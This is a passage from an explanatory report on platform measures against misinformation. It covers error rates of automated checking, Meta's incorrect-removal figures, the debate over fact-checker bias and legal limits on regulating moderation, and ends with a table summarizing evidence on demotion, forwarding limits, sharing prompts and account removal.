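Wrong verdicts matter more when a platform penalizes posts because of them. If a platform automatically demoted every post flagged by the 95%-accurate checker in the earlier example, 72% of the demoted posts would be true.

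Companies' figures on mistakes can be hard to interpret. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced in a quarter was removed incorrectly. For 200 billion pieces, that could still mean nearly 200 million mistaken removals. The share of removals that were mistaken would be more useful than the share of all content. The figure also excludes demotions, which users may never notice.

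Meta justified ending its US fact-checking program partly by saying that experts have political biases, and that these showed in what some fact-checkers chose to check and how. Full Fact (2025) called the accusation unproven, and Indicator notes that Zuckerberg offered no evidence for his own version of it. Poynter (2025) rejects the charges of partisanship and censorship. Accurate verdicts don't fully answer Meta's point, since a team could check only one party's falsehoods and get every one right. Automated checking could reduce that problem by covering far more posts, but whoever configures the program would influence what millions of people see, and on X that person works for an owner who has shared fabrications.

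The law leaves most of these choices to the companies. Guriev and colleagues note that the US Constitution prevents the government from regulating content moderation, and that EU rules cover only illegal content, which excludes much misinformation. Platforms can therefore withdraw a measure whenever they like, as Meta did in 2025.

Forwarding limits and reminders are less contentious because they don't require anyone to judge whether a message is true. But they hinder everyone who shares messages, including people passing on an accurate flood warning.

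The table lists the best available evidence for each measure.

| Measure | Outcome | Effect | Design | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check with label and demotion | Circulation of false stories | −8% | Checked and unchecked stories compared | Meta, outside the US |
| Demoting repeat offenders | Engagement per post or article | −16% to −47% | Periods with and without the penalty compared | Meta, outside the US |
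| Hiding repeat offenders' posts | Exposure in the feed | About −70% | Randomized experiment | Experiment only |
| | Belief | None detected | Same experiment | |
| Forwarding limit | Forwarding of much-forwarded messages | −70% | Company figure, before and after | WhatsApp |
| Prompt on unverified videos | Sharing | −24% | Company test | TikTok |
| Reminder before sharing | Sharing of false tweets | −11.5 points | Randomized experiment | Experiment only |
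| Offer of a fact-check | Sharing of false tweets | −13.6 points | Randomized experiment | Experiment only |
| Pausing fast-rising posts | Number of posts | Large in simulations | Modeled only | Routine for Meta's ads, rare for ordinary posts |
| Removing accounts | Circulation of misinformation | Fell, by an unknown amount | Natural experiment | Varies by platform |
| Withholding revenue | Posting of fabrications | Unknown | No published estimate | X; Meta, mainly outside the US |
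| Matching copies | Number of posts labeled | About 180 million in 2020 | Count of labels | X; Meta |
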